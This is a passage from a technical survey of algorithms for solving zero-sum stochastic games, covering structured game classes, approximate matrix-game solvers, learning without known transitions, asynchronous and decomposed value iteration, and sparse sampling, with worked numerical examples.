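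The number of combinations can still grow exponentially with the number of states. Raghavan listed finding efficient algorithms for switching-control games as an open problem. Every turn-based game is a switching-control game, so a polynomial-time algorithm for switching-control games would also solve turn-based games with any number of chance moves.

### Additive payoffs and transitions

Suppose the payoff and the probability of each next state are each the sum of a term that depends only on the maximiser's action and a term that depends only on the minimiser's. For example, a coin toss might decide whose action determines where play goes next. Every entry of the table then has the form f(a) + g(b), where f and g include the continuation values. The maximiser picks the largest f(a), the minimiser picks the smallest g(b), and the value is their sum.

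Each state therefore has a saddle point whatever the estimates are, so no linear program is needed. Building the table also takes less computation. With five actions per player, a program computes five values of f and five of g instead of 25 entries. Since optimal strategies need not randomise, Hoffman–Karp ends after finitely many rounds, and the exact values come from a system of linear equations in the original data. Raghavan described the problem of solving this class efficiently for long-run averages as open.

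### States that differ only by a constant

In another class, the payoff is c(s) + d(a,b) and the next state depends only on the two actions. Raghavan's term for this is separable rewards with state-independent transitions. All states have the same actions, and their tables differ only by the constant c(s), so the values have the form v(s) = c(s) + w. Substituting this into Shapley's equations gives

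w = val( d(a,b) + γ Σ p(s′|a,b) c(s′) ) / (1−γ).

One matrix game solves the whole stochastic game, however many states it has, and the same pair of mixtures is optimal in every state.

For example, suppose Chooser and Hider play repeatedly with γ = 0.9, and Chooser receives a bonus of 1 at the start of any round that follows a successful guess. The two states record whether a bonus is due. The discounted bonus adds 0.9 to both successful outcomes, so the matrix game has 1.9 and 2.9 on its diagonal and 0 elsewhere. Its value is 5.51/4.8, or about 1.148. The stochastic game is therefore worth 11.48 without a bonus due and 12.48 with one. Chooser names the left hand with probability 2.9/4.8, or about 60 percent, compared with 67 percent in the original game.

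### Pursuit games without randomising

A pursuit game on a graph can have an equilibrium without randomising even though the players move simultaneously. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Equilibrium Policy Generalization*, use this to replace value iteration by a search outward from the states where the pursuers have caught the evader. The search computes a number D for each state:

1. Set D = 0 at every capture state and put these states in a queue.
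2. Take the first state from the queue. Let P be the pursuers' positions there, and D its number.
3. Find the evader positions next to the one in this state from which every evader move, with the pursuers at P, leads to a state whose number is at most D.
4. Combine each of these with every arrangement from which the pursuers can move to P. If a combination has no number yet, give it D + 1 and add it to the queue.
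5. Continue until the queue is empty. States without a number get D = ∞.

From a state numbered D, the pursuers have a move that leads to a state with a smaller number whatever the evader does, so they can force a capture within D rounds. Each state enters the queue at most once, and the running time is proportional to the number of states, up to logarithmic factors.

In a game on five points in a line, one pursuer wins by coming within one step of the evader. Of the 25 states, 13 are capture states. The search gives the number 1 to two states, 2 to four and 3 to six. If the players start at opposite ends, the pursuer needs three rounds and the evader can do no better than stay put. With γ = 0.95 and a payoff of 1 for capture, the value of that start is 0.95³, or about 0.857.

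Lu, Zhang and colleagues prove that if the graph has no exits through which the evader can win, and the game has an equilibrium without randomising, then γ^D is the value of every state and the moves read from D form an equilibrium. Their model also assumes that every move succeeds. They point out that an equilibrium without randomising exists on every tree if being adjacent counts as a capture.

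The search can give the wrong value, as it does when one pursuer and one evader start on different corners of a triangle. Both can move to any corner or stay, and capture requires being on the same corner. The evader can avoid any move that the pursuer announces, so the search returns D = ∞, which implies a value of 0. But a pursuer who picks a corner at random has a one-in-three chance of capture each round. The correct value is γ/(3−2γ), which is about 0.86 at γ = 0.95.

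A program can test the condition after the search. At each state, it compares the capture time when the pursuers commit to a move first with the capture time when the evader commits first, using the computed D for later play. If the two agree at every state, each table has a saddle point and γ^D solves Shapley's equations, so the result is exact. In the triangle the two times are ∞ and 1, so the test fails there.

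If the test fails in a game without exits, the pursuers can still force a capture within D rounds wherever D is finite, so the numbers γ^D are lower bounds on the values. Value iteration started from these numbers produces a rising sequence. Lu, Zhang and colleagues call their strategy near-optimal in such games, but the theorem does not limit how much more the pursuers could win by randomising.

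The earlier pursuit game on the 7-by-7 grid has exits, so this search does not solve it. For such games, Lu, Zhang and colleagues assign pursuers to exits with a matching rule that is not guaranteed to be optimal. Even without exits, deciding whether the pursuers can always catch the evader is EXPTIME-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems solvable in exponential time, so every algorithm for it takes exponential time in the worst case.

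### How to recognise the structure

All of these classes except the pursuit games can be recognised from the game's data before any sweep.

| Structure | Test | Replacement for the matrix games |
|---|---|---|
| Turn-based | Each table has one row or one column | A maximum or minimum |
| Single controller | Transition probabilities are the same for all of one player's actions, and it is the same player in every state | One linear program |
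| Switching control | As above, but the player may differ between states | A sequence of linear programs |
| Additive | For payoffs and for each transition probability, entry (a,b) plus entry (1,1) equals entry (a,1) plus entry (1,b) | A maximum plus a minimum |
| Separable, state-independent | Payoff tables differ between states only by a constant, and transitions are identical | One matrix game |

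Each test reads every payoff and transition probability a fixed number of times, so it takes about as much work as building the tables for one sweep.

Data from measurements may pass a test only approximately. One can then solve a nearby game that has the structure exactly and bound the error. If no payoff changes by more than ε, and the changes in the transition probabilities for any pair of actions add up to at most δ in absolute value, the values change by at most

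( ε + γδR/(1−γ) ) / (1−γ),

where R is the largest absolute payoff in the nearby game. With R = 1, ε = 0 and δ = 0.001, this is about 0.09 at γ = 0.9 but 9.9 at γ = 0.99. A small departure from the structure can therefore matter a great deal when γ is close to 1.

### Structure in only some states

Value iteration can use a different method at each state. It can take a maximum or minimum where only one player has a choice, add a maximum and a minimum where the table is additive, and solve a linear program at the remaining states. If nine states in ten are turn-based and the other tables are typical, this removes about 90 percent of the linear programs but does not change the number of sweeps.

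An exact rational solution is harder to preserve. In the earlier example with √13, a single state where both players influence the next state was enough to make the value irrational. The values of states from which play can reach that state may then be irrational too.

The method for switching control still works if both players influence the next state in some states. It fixes the maximiser's mixtures in those states too, solves one linear program for everything else, and then updates the fixed mixtures by solving their matrix games. Each round still raises the values at least as much as a sweep, so the method converges, although it may no longer finish in finitely many rounds. It makes sense when these states are few and γ is close to 1.

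Some games also split into parts that play can never re-enter after leaving. One can solve the final parts first, treat their values as fixed payoffs, and work backwards, using whichever method suits each part. *The Simple Strategy-Iteration Method is Strongly Polynomial* (2026) concerns deterministic games in which each such part belongs to one player. Qiao and Yao extend the backward method to parts that contain both players' states, as long as each minimiser state has at most one action that stays inside the part. Their algorithm takes on the order of S²M operations for any discount factor, where M is the total number of actions. It also solves the games on which Dantzig's rule takes exponentially long.

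## Solving each matrix game only partly

Most games lack the structure that makes solving matrix games unnecessary. A program can still save work by stopping the solver for each matrix game before it reaches the exact solution, but every value it records then contains an error. The acceptable size of that error depends on how errors spread from sweep to sweep.

### How solver errors add up

Suppose that in every sweep the solver finds each state's value to within δ. Let eₖ be the largest error of any estimate after k sweeps. An exact sweep would reduce it to at most γeₖ, and the solver adds at most δ, so

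eₖ₊₁ ≤ γeₖ + δ.

Applying this repeatedly gives

eₖ ≤ γᵏe₀ + δ(1 + γ + γ² + … + γᵏ⁻¹) ≤ γᵏe₀ + δ/(1−γ).

The first term vanishes as k grows, which leaves a final error of at most δ/(1−γ). No smaller bound holds in general. In a game with one state and a payoff of 0, if the solver always returns a value that is δ too high, the estimates converge to δ/(1−γ).

For γ = 0.99 and a target of 0.01, δ must therefore be below 0.0001, because a solver error of exactly 0.0001 would use up the whole allowance and leave none for stopping after finitely many sweeps. With payoffs of at most 1, setting δ = 0.00005 and running 986 sweeps instead of 917 splits the allowance evenly between the two errors. The table entries can be as large as 100, so the solver needs more than six correct digits. For a 0.01-equilibrium, the limit from Badger and colleagues is far stricter, about 0.00000013.

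Early sweeps can be much less accurate than late ones, because each later sweep multiplies an old error by at most γ. At γ = 0.99, an error made 459 sweeps before the end shrinks to at most 1 percent of its original size. If the solver's error is always at most (1−γ)/2 times the current error of the estimates, each sweep still multiplies the estimates' error by at most (1+γ)/2. The number of sweeps roughly doubles, from 917 to 1,838, but the solver's error can be as large as 0.5 in the first sweeps.

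### Iterative solvers for one table

Fictitious play is one of the oldest ways to approximate the solution of a matrix game. In each step, each player chooses the best reply to the average of the opponent's past actions. The two players' average actions are the approximate solution. Each step adds one column of the matrix to the running totals for the rows and one row to the totals for the columns, then finds the best entry in each list. This takes A + B additions and about as many comparisons.

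The next table shows fictitious play in the game between Chooser and Hider, which has value 2/3. Both players start with the left hand and choose it whenever there is a tie.

| Steps | Chooser's average guarantees | Hider's average limits the loss to | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.600 | 0.800 | 0.200 |
| 100 | 0.620 | 0.710 | 0.090 |
| 1,000 | 0.666 | 0.694 | 0.028 |

Taking a hundred times as many steps makes the gap about seven times smaller. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the averages converge in every matrix game, but the classical bound on their speed is weak. It guarantees only that the error after t steps is at most of order t^(−1/(A+B−2)), where A and B are the numbers of actions available to the two players. With five actions per player, this is t^(−1/8).

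The multiplicative weights method has a better guarantee. Each player gives every action a weight and chooses actions with probabilities proportional to the weights. After each step, the maximiser multiplies the weight of row a by exp(ηg(a)), where g(a) is the row's expected payoff against the minimiser's current mixture and η is a small step size. The minimiser does the same with exp(−ηg(b)). A step takes about 2AB multiplications. Cen, Chi and colleagues (2022), in *Faster Last-iterate Convergence of Policy Optimization in Zero-Sum Markov Games*, credit Freund and Schapire with showing that the error of the average mixtures shrinks like 1/√T over T steps. The mixtures must be averaged because the current ones can move away from the equilibrium.

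An optimistic version uses the latest payoffs as a forecast of the next ones and adjusts the mixed strategies in advance. After T steps, its average error shrinks like 1/T, and each step takes nearly the same amount of computation.

Regret matching needs no step size. An action's regret is how much more it would have earned so far than the mixtures the player used, and the player chooses actions with probability proportional to their positive regrets. The error of regret matching also shrinks like 1/√T. Its error bound grows with the square root of the number of actions, whereas the bound for multiplicative weights grows only with the square root of the logarithm of that number.

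The table below compares the computation needed for one matrix game with entries between 0 and 1. The figures for linear programs use the earlier bound for interior-point methods. These figures and those for the optimistic version omit constant factors.

| Actions per player | Error allowed | Linear program | Multiplicative weights | Optimistic version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 | 1,800 | 16,000 | 1,600 |
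| 5 | 0.0001 | 7,300 | 16 billion | 1.6 million |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 410 billion | 280 billion | 2.8 billion |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 | 820 billion | 2.8 quadrillion | 280 billion |

The work of solving a linear program depends only logarithmically on the required accuracy. Making the error a thousand times smaller multiplies the linear program's work on a small table by four, while the optimistic method needs a thousand times as many steps. Discounting makes the comparison worse for iterative methods. At γ = 0.99, payoffs between 0 and 1 can produce entries up to 100 apart, so an error of 0.0001 is only a millionth of the range. With five actions per player, the optimistic method needs about 160 million multiplications per table, compared with 11,000 operations for the linear program.

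These figures assume that the solver starts afresh in every sweep, but it can instead continue from its previous mixtures. Some methods go as far as taking only one step at each state before the values change again.

### Taking one step per state

The method can become unstable if a program takes one step and then immediately records the payoff of the new mixtures as the state's value. Wei, Lee and colleagues (2021) explain in *Last-iterate Convergence of Decentralized Optimistic Gradient Descent/Ascent* that this happens because the table at a state depends on the values of the states that follow. When the mixtures at those later states change quickly, so does the table, and the mixtures at the earlier state have to keep adjusting to it. These adjustments then disturb the tables of the states before it.

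Averaging past mixtures doesn't solve this in a stochastic game. It evens out the swings in a matrix game because the payoff is linear in each player's mixture. In a stochastic game, changing a mixture also changes how often play visits each state, so the total payoff is not linear in a stationary strategy.

The solution is to change the values more slowly than the mixtures. Wei and colleagues update each value by

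new v(s) = (1−α) v(s) + α × (payoff of the current mixtures),

where α shrinks towards 0. A small α keeps the tables nearly still while the mixtures adjust, but if it is too small, the values take too long to reach the solution.

Cen and colleagues use a constant α. Their method also adds a reward for randomising, τ times the entropy of a player's mixture, where the entropy of x is −Σ x(a) ln x(a). The rewards give every table a unique solution. In each state, the algorithm keeps a value v, a table q, a pair of mixtures x and y, and a pair of predictions x′ and y′. All mixtures start out uniform. Each iteration then does the following in every state:

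1. Replace x(a) by a number proportional to x(a)^(1−ητ) × exp(η Σ q(a,b) y′(b)), and y(b) by one proportional to y(b)^(1−ητ) × exp(−η Σ q(a,b) x′(a)).
2. Apply the same formulas again, starting from the new x and y but with the same payoffs, to obtain the next predictions.
3. Rebuild the table as q(a,b) = r(s,a,b) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a,b) v(s′).
4. Move v a fraction α = ητ of the way towards the payoff of the new predictions in this table, including the entropy rewards.

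The exponent 1−ητ makes the weights more equal, which keeps old choices from dominating the mixtures. If the table stayed fixed, each round of steps 1 and 2 would multiply the remaining error by about 1−ητ, for a suitable η. Since τ is less than 1, the values change at a lower rate than the mixtures, whose rate is η.

The convergence theorem of Cen and colleagues assumes payoffs between 0 and 1 and a step size of at most (1−γ)³/(32,000 S). After t iterations, the two players' possible gains from deviating, with entropy rewards included, add up to at most a constant times

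(1 − (1−γ)ητ/4)ᵗ.

Dropping the rewards adds at most τ(ln A + ln B)/(1−γ) to these gains. If τ is (1−γ)ε/(2(ln A + ln B)), this is ε/2, and the method finds an ε-equilibrium in about

S / ((1−γ)⁵ε)

iterations, up to constants and logarithms. The guarantee applies to both players' final predictions, so neither has to average past strategies.

The theorem's constants are so large that, for a game with 10 states, five actions per player, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the step size can be at most about 3 × 10⁻⁹ and an equilibrium is guaranteed only after about 4 × 10¹⁵ iterations. Value iteration needs 72 sweeps for the same game, or about 730 small linear programs including those for the final strategies. Cen and colleagues note that the step-size limit covers the worst case and that some games may allow larger steps. The theorem proves convergence at a polynomial rate, but it gives no reason to expect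 less computation than value iteration requires.

Solving each table more fully has the better bound in the comparison by Cen and colleagues. Value iteration with similar steps as an inner solver needs about 1/((1−γ)³ε) steps per state in total, which is smaller than the bound for their single-step method by a factor of S/(1−γ)², or 1,000 in the example. Single-step methods are attractive mainly because they avoid nested loops and because each player only needs the expected payoffs of their own actions, although in the method of Cen and colleagues the players also have to tell each other the entropy of their mixtures.

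The method of Wei and colleagues uses no entropy rewards. Each player moves their mixture a small distance in the direction that improves their payoff, replaces it with the nearest valid mixture, and takes a second such step as a prediction. After T iterations, the squared distance to the set of equilibria is at most a constant divided by T, but the constant depends on the game and can be very large.

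Policy-gradient methods apply the same idea to the payoff of the whole game instead of a table at each state. Wei and colleagues report that Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich proved in 2020 that such a method converges if one player learns more slowly than the other, but only the slower player is guaranteed to reach an optimal strategy. *Symmetric Policy Optimization for Zero-Sum Markov Games* classifies the single-step methods that keep separate value estimates as forms of value iteration. These estimates approximate the value of the game, not the payoff of the current strategies.

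*Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games* (2026) extends single-step methods to finite-length games with more than two players, where players compete in pairs and the players' payoffs sum to zero.

### When the transition probabilities are unknown

A program that doesn't know the transition probabilities can't build the tables, so it has to estimate them from play. Littman's minimax-Q, the algorithm he tested on the soccer game, keeps an estimate q(s,a,b) for every state and pair of actions. After a round with payoff r in which play moves to s′, it sets

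q(s,a,b) ← (1−α) q(s,a,b) + α( r + γ v(s′) ),

then solves the matrix game q(s,·,·) to update v(s) and the strategy there. Minimax-Q therefore replaces the average over next states with observed samples, but it still solves a matrix game after every round.

Wei and colleagues note that minimax-Q converges under some conditions, but always to a strategy that is optimal against the strongest opponent, so it doesn't learn to exploit a weak one. It also has to observe the opponent's actions to determine which Q-table entry to update.

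*Efficient exploration of zero-sum stochastic games* studies a learner that controls both players during practice. One of the paper's most successful methods repeatedly draws a game at random from those that fit the observations so far, solves it, and plays its equilibrium to gather more data. This method also relies on linear programs.

Smoothed best-response learning avoids solving matrix games altogether. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Decentralized Best-Response-Based Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Stochastic Games*, combine it with value iteration. Each player keeps one number q(s,a) for each of their own actions, which estimates the action's payoff against the opponent's current mixture. The values v stay fixed for K rounds, and in each round the player

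1. moves the mixture in every state slightly towards the smoothed best reply, which gives action a a probability proportional to exp(q(s,a)/τ),
2. plays an action from the mixture in the current state s and observes the payoff r and the next state s′,
3. moves q(s,a) for that action towards r + γv(s′).

After K rounds, each v(s) is set to the average of q(s,a) under the current mixture, and the process repeats. The player never sees the opponent's actions. Updating the mixture in one state takes a number of operations proportional to A, and no step requires a linear program. The mixtures change more slowly than q so that q can track their payoffs. The two players keep separate value estimates that may not be exact opposites, so the matrix games may not be exactly zero-sum during learning.

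Smoothing introduces a bias proportional to τ, so getting close to equilibrium requires a small τ. But a player using the smoothed reply then almost never chooses actions that look bad. With two actions, γ = 0.9 and τ = 0.1, the lower limit on an action's probability is about 10⁻⁸⁷, so the player may never discover that an estimate is wrong. Chen and colleagues solve this problem by mixing a share τ of uniformly random play into each smoothed reply. The number of rounds needed for an ε-equilibrium then grows like 1/ε⁸ instead of exponentially in 1/ε.

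A newer method, from Zhang (2026), *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback*, needs far fewer rounds. It keeps two lists of values where earlier methods used one for both tasks. The first is a fast-moving average that estimates the current payoffs from noisy samples. The second supplies the continuation values. It changes only after every state has provided at least one new observation, and each change is limited in size. Otherwise, the table at a rarely visited state could change many times before the players could adjust their mixtures there.

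The table shows how the number of observed rounds grows when all other features of the game stay fixed, ignoring logarithms.

| Method | Observed rounds | Effect of halving ε |
|---|---|---|
| Best value-based methods | 1/ε² | × 4 |
| Zhang | 1/ε⁴ | × 16 |
| Chen and colleagues | 1/ε⁸ | × 256 |
| Wei and colleagues | 1/ε⁸ | × 256 |

*Symmetric Policy Optimization for Zero-Sum Markov Games* describes the bound in the first row as optimal. In the last three rows, each player learns without seeing the other's actions, and the bounds hold only if play keeps returning to every state whatever the players do. Of these, the bound of Chen and colleagues holds on average for the final strategies, while Zhang's holds with high probability in all rounds at once.

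The number of rounds needed is hard to judge from such rates. With five actions per player, γ = 0.9 and at most 100 rounds on average to reach any state, Zhang's bound gives about 10¹⁹ rounds for ε = 0.1, even with a hidden constant of 1 and logarithmic factors ignored. When the transition probabilities are known, there is little reason to learn from samples.

### Large action sets

If a player has thousands of actions, even building the table is expensive. The double-oracle method builds only part of it:

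1. Start with a few rows and columns and solve this small matrix game exactly.
2. Find the best row in the full table against the minimiser's mixture, and the best column against the maximiser's.
3. If neither improves on the small game's value, stop. Otherwise add them to the small game and solve it again.

The payoffs of the two best replies bound the value of the full game from above and below, so one can also stop once these bounds are close enough.

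Suppose the small game for the earlier table with three rows and two columns starts with row 2 and column 1, where the payoff is 2. The maximiser's best reply to column 1 is row 1, which earns 4, so the maximiser adds row 1. The minimiser then adds column 2. The resulting two-by-two game has value 2.4, and row 3 earns only 1.6 against the minimiser's mixture, so the method stops without adding row 3.

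Suppose a table has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, and the method stops at a small game with ten of each. It has then computed about 20,000 entries instead of a million. The earlier bound for a linear program, without the logarithm, is about 9,000 for the final small game and 90 billion for the full one. In the worst case, the method adds every action and takes more work than solving the full table once.

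The method works best when a program can find best replies without trying every action. In *Layered Graph Security Games*, Černý, Ling and colleagues (2024) study contests such as patrols against intruders, in which each player commits to a whole route in advance. The number of routes grows exponentially with their length. When the intruder's payoff depends on avoiding every interception, even finding a best reply can be intractable. They therefore search for one with a mixed integer program, which is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers.

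In experiments on maps of cities and parks, equilibria used only a tiny share of the possible routes, and the method found approximate equilibria efficiently in many games. Running times often depended more on the layout and the targets' values than on the size of the map. These games are one-shot because neither player learns anything during play. In a stochastic game, a sweep would have to run the method at every state, although it could start each state's matrix game with the actions that were useful in the previous sweep.

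### Where exact programs remain the better choice

When each player has only a few actions, solving each matrix game exactly with a linear program is usually better, especially if γ is close to 1 or the answer must be accurate. The two methods can also be combined, with rough solutions in the first sweeps and linear programs in the last ones. The linear programs then also supply the final strategies.

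Steps that take less computation are more promising when tables are large. In the pursuit game with four pursuers, the tables have about 480 billion entries in total. Building them all and taking one multiplicative weights step at every state takes roughly 1.4 trillion multiplications, or 24 minutes at a billion per second. An exact sweep takes 3.3 days at one millisecond per state, about 200 times as long. The single-step method is therefore faster only if it can match the 90 exact sweeps in fewer than about 18,000 iterations, and the known theorems don't guarantee that it can.

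## Updating only some of the states

A program can also save work by choosing which states to update and in what order. The smallest change is to update every state but use each new value immediately. The largest is to examine only the states that could follow from the current one.

### Updating in place

An ordinary sweep computes every new estimate from the old list of values. An in-place sweep keeps one list and overwrites each state's estimate as soon as it has solved that state's matrix game, so calculations later in the sweep use the new estimates. Numerical analysts call this the Gauss–Seidel method and the ordinary sweep the Jacobi method. With four pursuers on the 7-by-7 grid, keeping one list instead of two reduces the memory needed from 4.5 gigabytes to 2.3.

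An in-place sweep, like an ordinary one, multiplies the error by at most γ. Suppose two lists of estimates differ by at most d in any state, and both are swept in place in the same order. In the first state, the tables use only old estimates, so the new estimates differ by at most γd. In later states, the tables can also use new estimates, but these differ by no more than the old ones did, so the table entries and the values of the matrix games still differ by at most γd. An in-place sweep leaves the true values unchanged, so taking them as one of the two lists gives the bound on the error. The bound holds for any order of the states, even one that changes from sweep to sweep, and the usual stopping rule for values still applies.

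Kushner proved in *The Gauss-Seidel Numerical Procedure for Markov Stochastic Games* that in-place sweeps converge for games, which others had already proved for one-player problems. The proof treats an in-place sweep as an ordinary sweep with different transition probabilities, which account for the updates made earlier in the same sweep. In-place sweeps usually converge faster because an error that passes through a freshly updated state is discounted more than once. If the estimates start at −R/(1−γ), they only rise, and an in-place sweep is never less accurate than an ordinary one because every table entry it uses is at least as high as in the ordinary sweep and no higher than its true value.

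The order in which states are updated can greatly affect the number of sweeps needed. In a corridor of 100 states where play always moves one step towards the exit, a single in-place sweep starting at the exit finds all the values. Sweeping in the opposite direction takes 100 sweeps, as many as the ordinary method, because each sweep carries information back by only one state. Kushner recommends starting near the states where play ends. If there are none, reversing the order from one sweep to the next often helps.

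For long-run average payoffs, Kushner warns that the in-place version may not converge under conditions that suffice for the ordinary one. The in-place version also needs a condition on the modified transition probabilities.

### Parallel sweeps

With S processors, all the matrix games of an ordinary sweep could be solved at the same time, but in-place sweeps allow less parallel work because later states have to wait for earlier ones. If every state depends on every other, one in-place sweep takes S steps, and S processors could complete S ordinary sweeps in the same time. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis (1991) report that these S ordinary sweeps give estimates at least as accurate as the single in-place sweep, provided that the updates preserve order and the estimates never rise. The Shapley operator preserves order, and starting from R/(1−γ) ensures that the estimates never rise.

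In most large games each state depends on only a few others, so a program can recover much of the parallelism by colouring the states. If no state's table uses the value of another state of the same colour, the program can solve all the matrix games of one colour at the same time. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis note that finding the smallest number of colours is NP-hard in general, but that simple rules often give good colourings.

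In pursuit on a grid, it is easy to divide the states into groups that can be updated in parallel. The squares are coloured like a chessboard, and the states are grouped by the colours on which the agents stand. An agent that moves lands on the other colour, so play cannot go from one state to a different state in the same group in a single round. Five agents give 2⁵ = 32 groups with about nine million states each. Each group is large enough to keep a thousand processors busy, so in-place updates would lose almost no parallelism.

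*Simultaneous Solving of Batched Linear Programs on a GPU* (2018) shows that graphics processors can speed up even small linear programs if they solve them in batches. In *Solving Batched Linear Programs on GPU and Multicore CPU* (2016), Gurung and Ray solved nearly four million programs of size 5 in one batch, 63 times as fast as a standard solver solving them in sequence. For six million programs of size 28, the speedup was 34-fold. These figures are for one of several types of linear program they tested, so matrix games may gain less.

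### Updates in any order

Asynchronous value iteration updates states individually instead of in sweeps. Each processor picks a state, solves that state's matrix game with whatever estimates it has received, and sends out the result, while other processors may still be using older estimates. This converges if every state keeps being updated and every outdated estimate eventually drops out of use. If all estimates in use are within d of the true values, any update gives an estimate within γd. Once every state has been updated and the older estimates are gone, all estimates are within γd, and the same argument applies with γd in place of d.

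*Doubly-Asynchronous Value Iteration* (2022) proves a similar result for one-player problems without delays: each full round of updates multiplies the error by at most γ. How long a round takes depends on the delays. *AsyncQVI* (2018) gives a convergence rate for bounded delays and points out that no rate is possible if delays can be arbitrarily long. Learning from play also updates one entry at a time, and *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (2021) states the corresponding condition for Littman's minimax-Q, which is that every combination of a state and a pair of actions must occur infinitely often.

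Policy iteration is less reliable than value iteration when states are updated asynchronously. Bertsekas and Yu, in *Distributed Asynchronous Policy Iteration in Dynamic Programming*, cite a result by Williams and Baird that the natural asynchronous version can fail even under favourable conditions. The modified method for games in *Distributed Asynchronous Policy Iteration for Sequential Zero-Sum Games and Minimax Control* avoids this problem and lets each processor work on its own part of the state space.

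Because states can be updated in any order, a program can concentrate on those where an update matters. If the estimates of a state's possible successors have changed by at most c since its last update, a new update would change its own estimate by at most γc, so the program can postpone it. *Anytime computation algorithms for approach-evasion differential games* (2013) uses a related idea to approximate a continuous game by a growing set of sample points. A new point affects only some of the existing values, so the algorithm passes updates backwards from that point instead of recomputing everything.

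Another approach is to simulate play. For turn-based games, *Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games* (2018) describes an algorithm that keeps an upper and a lower bound for each state, simulates a run from the starting state, and updates only the states on that run. The algorithm can stop once the two bounds at the starting state are close, even if it has never updated large parts of the game.

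### Solving groups of states from the end backwards

A strongly connected component is a maximal group of states that can all reach each other. One state can reach another if some sequence of actions leads there with positive probability. Play that leaves a component never returns, because any states it visited before returning would belong to that component too. The components can therefore be ordered so that play never moves from a later component to an earlier one.

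The decomposition method solves the last components first and treats their values as fixed payoffs in the components that lead to them. The result is exact if the program solves each component exactly. A component's tables use only the values of its own states and of states in later components, whose true values are already known. With those later values fixed, a sweep over the component is still a contraction with factor γ, so the component's equations have exactly one solution. The true values of the component's states in the whole game satisfy these equations, so they are the solution. The same argument applies to each component in turn, so every state gets its true value.

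Zhu proves this for games with simultaneous moves. The method comes from Markov decision processes, and *Comparison of Algorithms for Simple Stochastic Games (Full Version)* (2020) notes that it also works for two players because the order of the components does not depend on the number of players. Finding the components takes time proportional to the number of states and transitions, as *Simple Stochastic Stopping Games* (2024) mentions, so it adds little to the work of a single sweep.

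### An example with five states

In the following game with γ = 0.5, each player picks the first or the second action in every state. The payoff depends only on whether the two choices match.

| State | Payoff if they match | Payoff if they differ | Next state if they match | Next state if they differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 2 if both pick the first, 3 if both pick the second | 5 |
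| 2 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | −1 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

States 2 and 3 can reach each other, so they form one component. Each other state is its own component. Starting from the end, the order is state 5, then 4, then 2 and 3 together, then 1.

In state 5 the players repeat the same matrix game forever. Its value is 1, so v(5) = 1/(1−0.5) = 2. In state 4 the discounted continuation value adds 0.5 × 2 = 1 to every entry. The entries become 2 for a match and 0 otherwise, so v(4) = 1.

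In states 2 and 3, both players mix evenly whatever the estimates are, because both matches are worth the same and so are both mismatches. The value is the average of the two outcomes:

v(2) = ½(2 + 0.5v(3)) + ½(0.5 × 1)
v(3) = ½(4 + 0.5v(2)) + ½(0.5v(2)).

The solution is v(2) = 2 and v(3) = 3. State 1 then has the table

| | First action | Second action |
|---|---|---|
| **First action** | 1 | 0 |
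| **Second action** | 0 | 1.5 |

and v(1) = 1.5/2.5 = 0.6. The maximiser picks the first action with probability 0.6.

Ordinary value iteration from zeros takes 8 sweeps to pass the stopping test for an accuracy of 0.01, so it solves 40 matrix games. The decomposition needs one matrix game each for states 5, 4 and 1. If a program solves states 2 and 3 by value iteration instead of by hand, it needs 6 sweeps to pass the same test, or 12 matrix games, for a total of 15. Updating states 2 and 3 in place would reduce the 6 sweeps to 5.

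The order also shows which values a change to the game affects. If a payoff in state 1 changes, only that state's matrix game has to be solved again, because no other state can reach state 1. A change in state 5 affects every value. Zhu uses this property to add a newly discovered phishing attack to a model of a computer intrusion without solving the existing model again.

### Games without cycles

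If play can never return to a state, every component is a single state. When that state is updated, every entry in its table is already known, so solving one matrix game gives its exact value. The whole game therefore requires solving S matrix games. The corridor of 100 states requires 100, compared with 10,000 for 100 ordinary sweeps.

The calculation does not rely on contraction, so it also works without discounting. Zhu shows that it also finds an equilibrium of a general-sum game without cycles, whichever equilibrium of the local game one picks at each state.

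A deadline removes cycles from any game, because the number of rounds left becomes part of the state and can only fall, but it does not reduce the work. With T rounds, each of the S original states has T copies, and solving each copy once means solving ST matrix games, as many as in T ordinary sweeps.

### Inexact components, and games with only one

When a program solves each component only to within δ, each component's error passes to the components that lead into it. These errors add up as solver errors do from sweep to sweep, so the total error stays below δ/(1−γ) however long the chain of components.

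Without discounting, errors do not shrink as they pass from one component to the next. *Optimistic and Topological Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games* (2022) describes a chain of components in which the gap between the upper and lower bounds grows with each component. For turn-based games, it corrects this by reading off both players' strategies after solving a component, computing their exact payoffs, and improving the strategies by strategy iteration if necessary, so that the component passes on exact values. *Sound Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games* (2024) notes that without such a correction, the standard method can fail to terminate in practice.

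The decomposition saves nothing when the game is one component. In the chase on a board, both players can always walk back to where they were, so all 10,000 states form one component. A few irreversible events barely help. With two pursuers and two evaders on a 7-by-7 grid, a capture is final, so the game splits into a part with both evaders and smaller parts with one. The first part has 49⁴ states, or about 5.8 million, while the smaller parts have only 235,000 in total. Even if solving the smaller parts took no time, the saving would be about 4 percent.

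The method works best for games that go through many stages of similar size, such as projects, campaigns or intrusions. Zhu cites a study of a network with 39 segments in which a decomposed model of about 10⁴ nodes replaces a single game tree of about 10²⁵ nodes. Most of that reduction comes from not listing every history separately, as the tree does, and a flat list of states would also avoid this.

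### Sparse sampling

A player in the middle of a game needs a mixed strategy only for the current state. Looking ahead from that state can be possible even when the game has too many states to process, or infinitely many.

Kearns and colleagues proposed a method for this that needs only a simulator, which returns a random next state for any state and pair of actions. To plan T rounds ahead from state s, it does the following:

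1. If T = 0, solve the matrix game of immediate payoffs at s.
2. Otherwise, draw m next states for each pair of actions.
3. Apply the whole procedure to each of these states with T − 1 rounds left.
4. Build a table at s by adding to each immediate payoff the average of the m values found for that pair of actions, and solve it.

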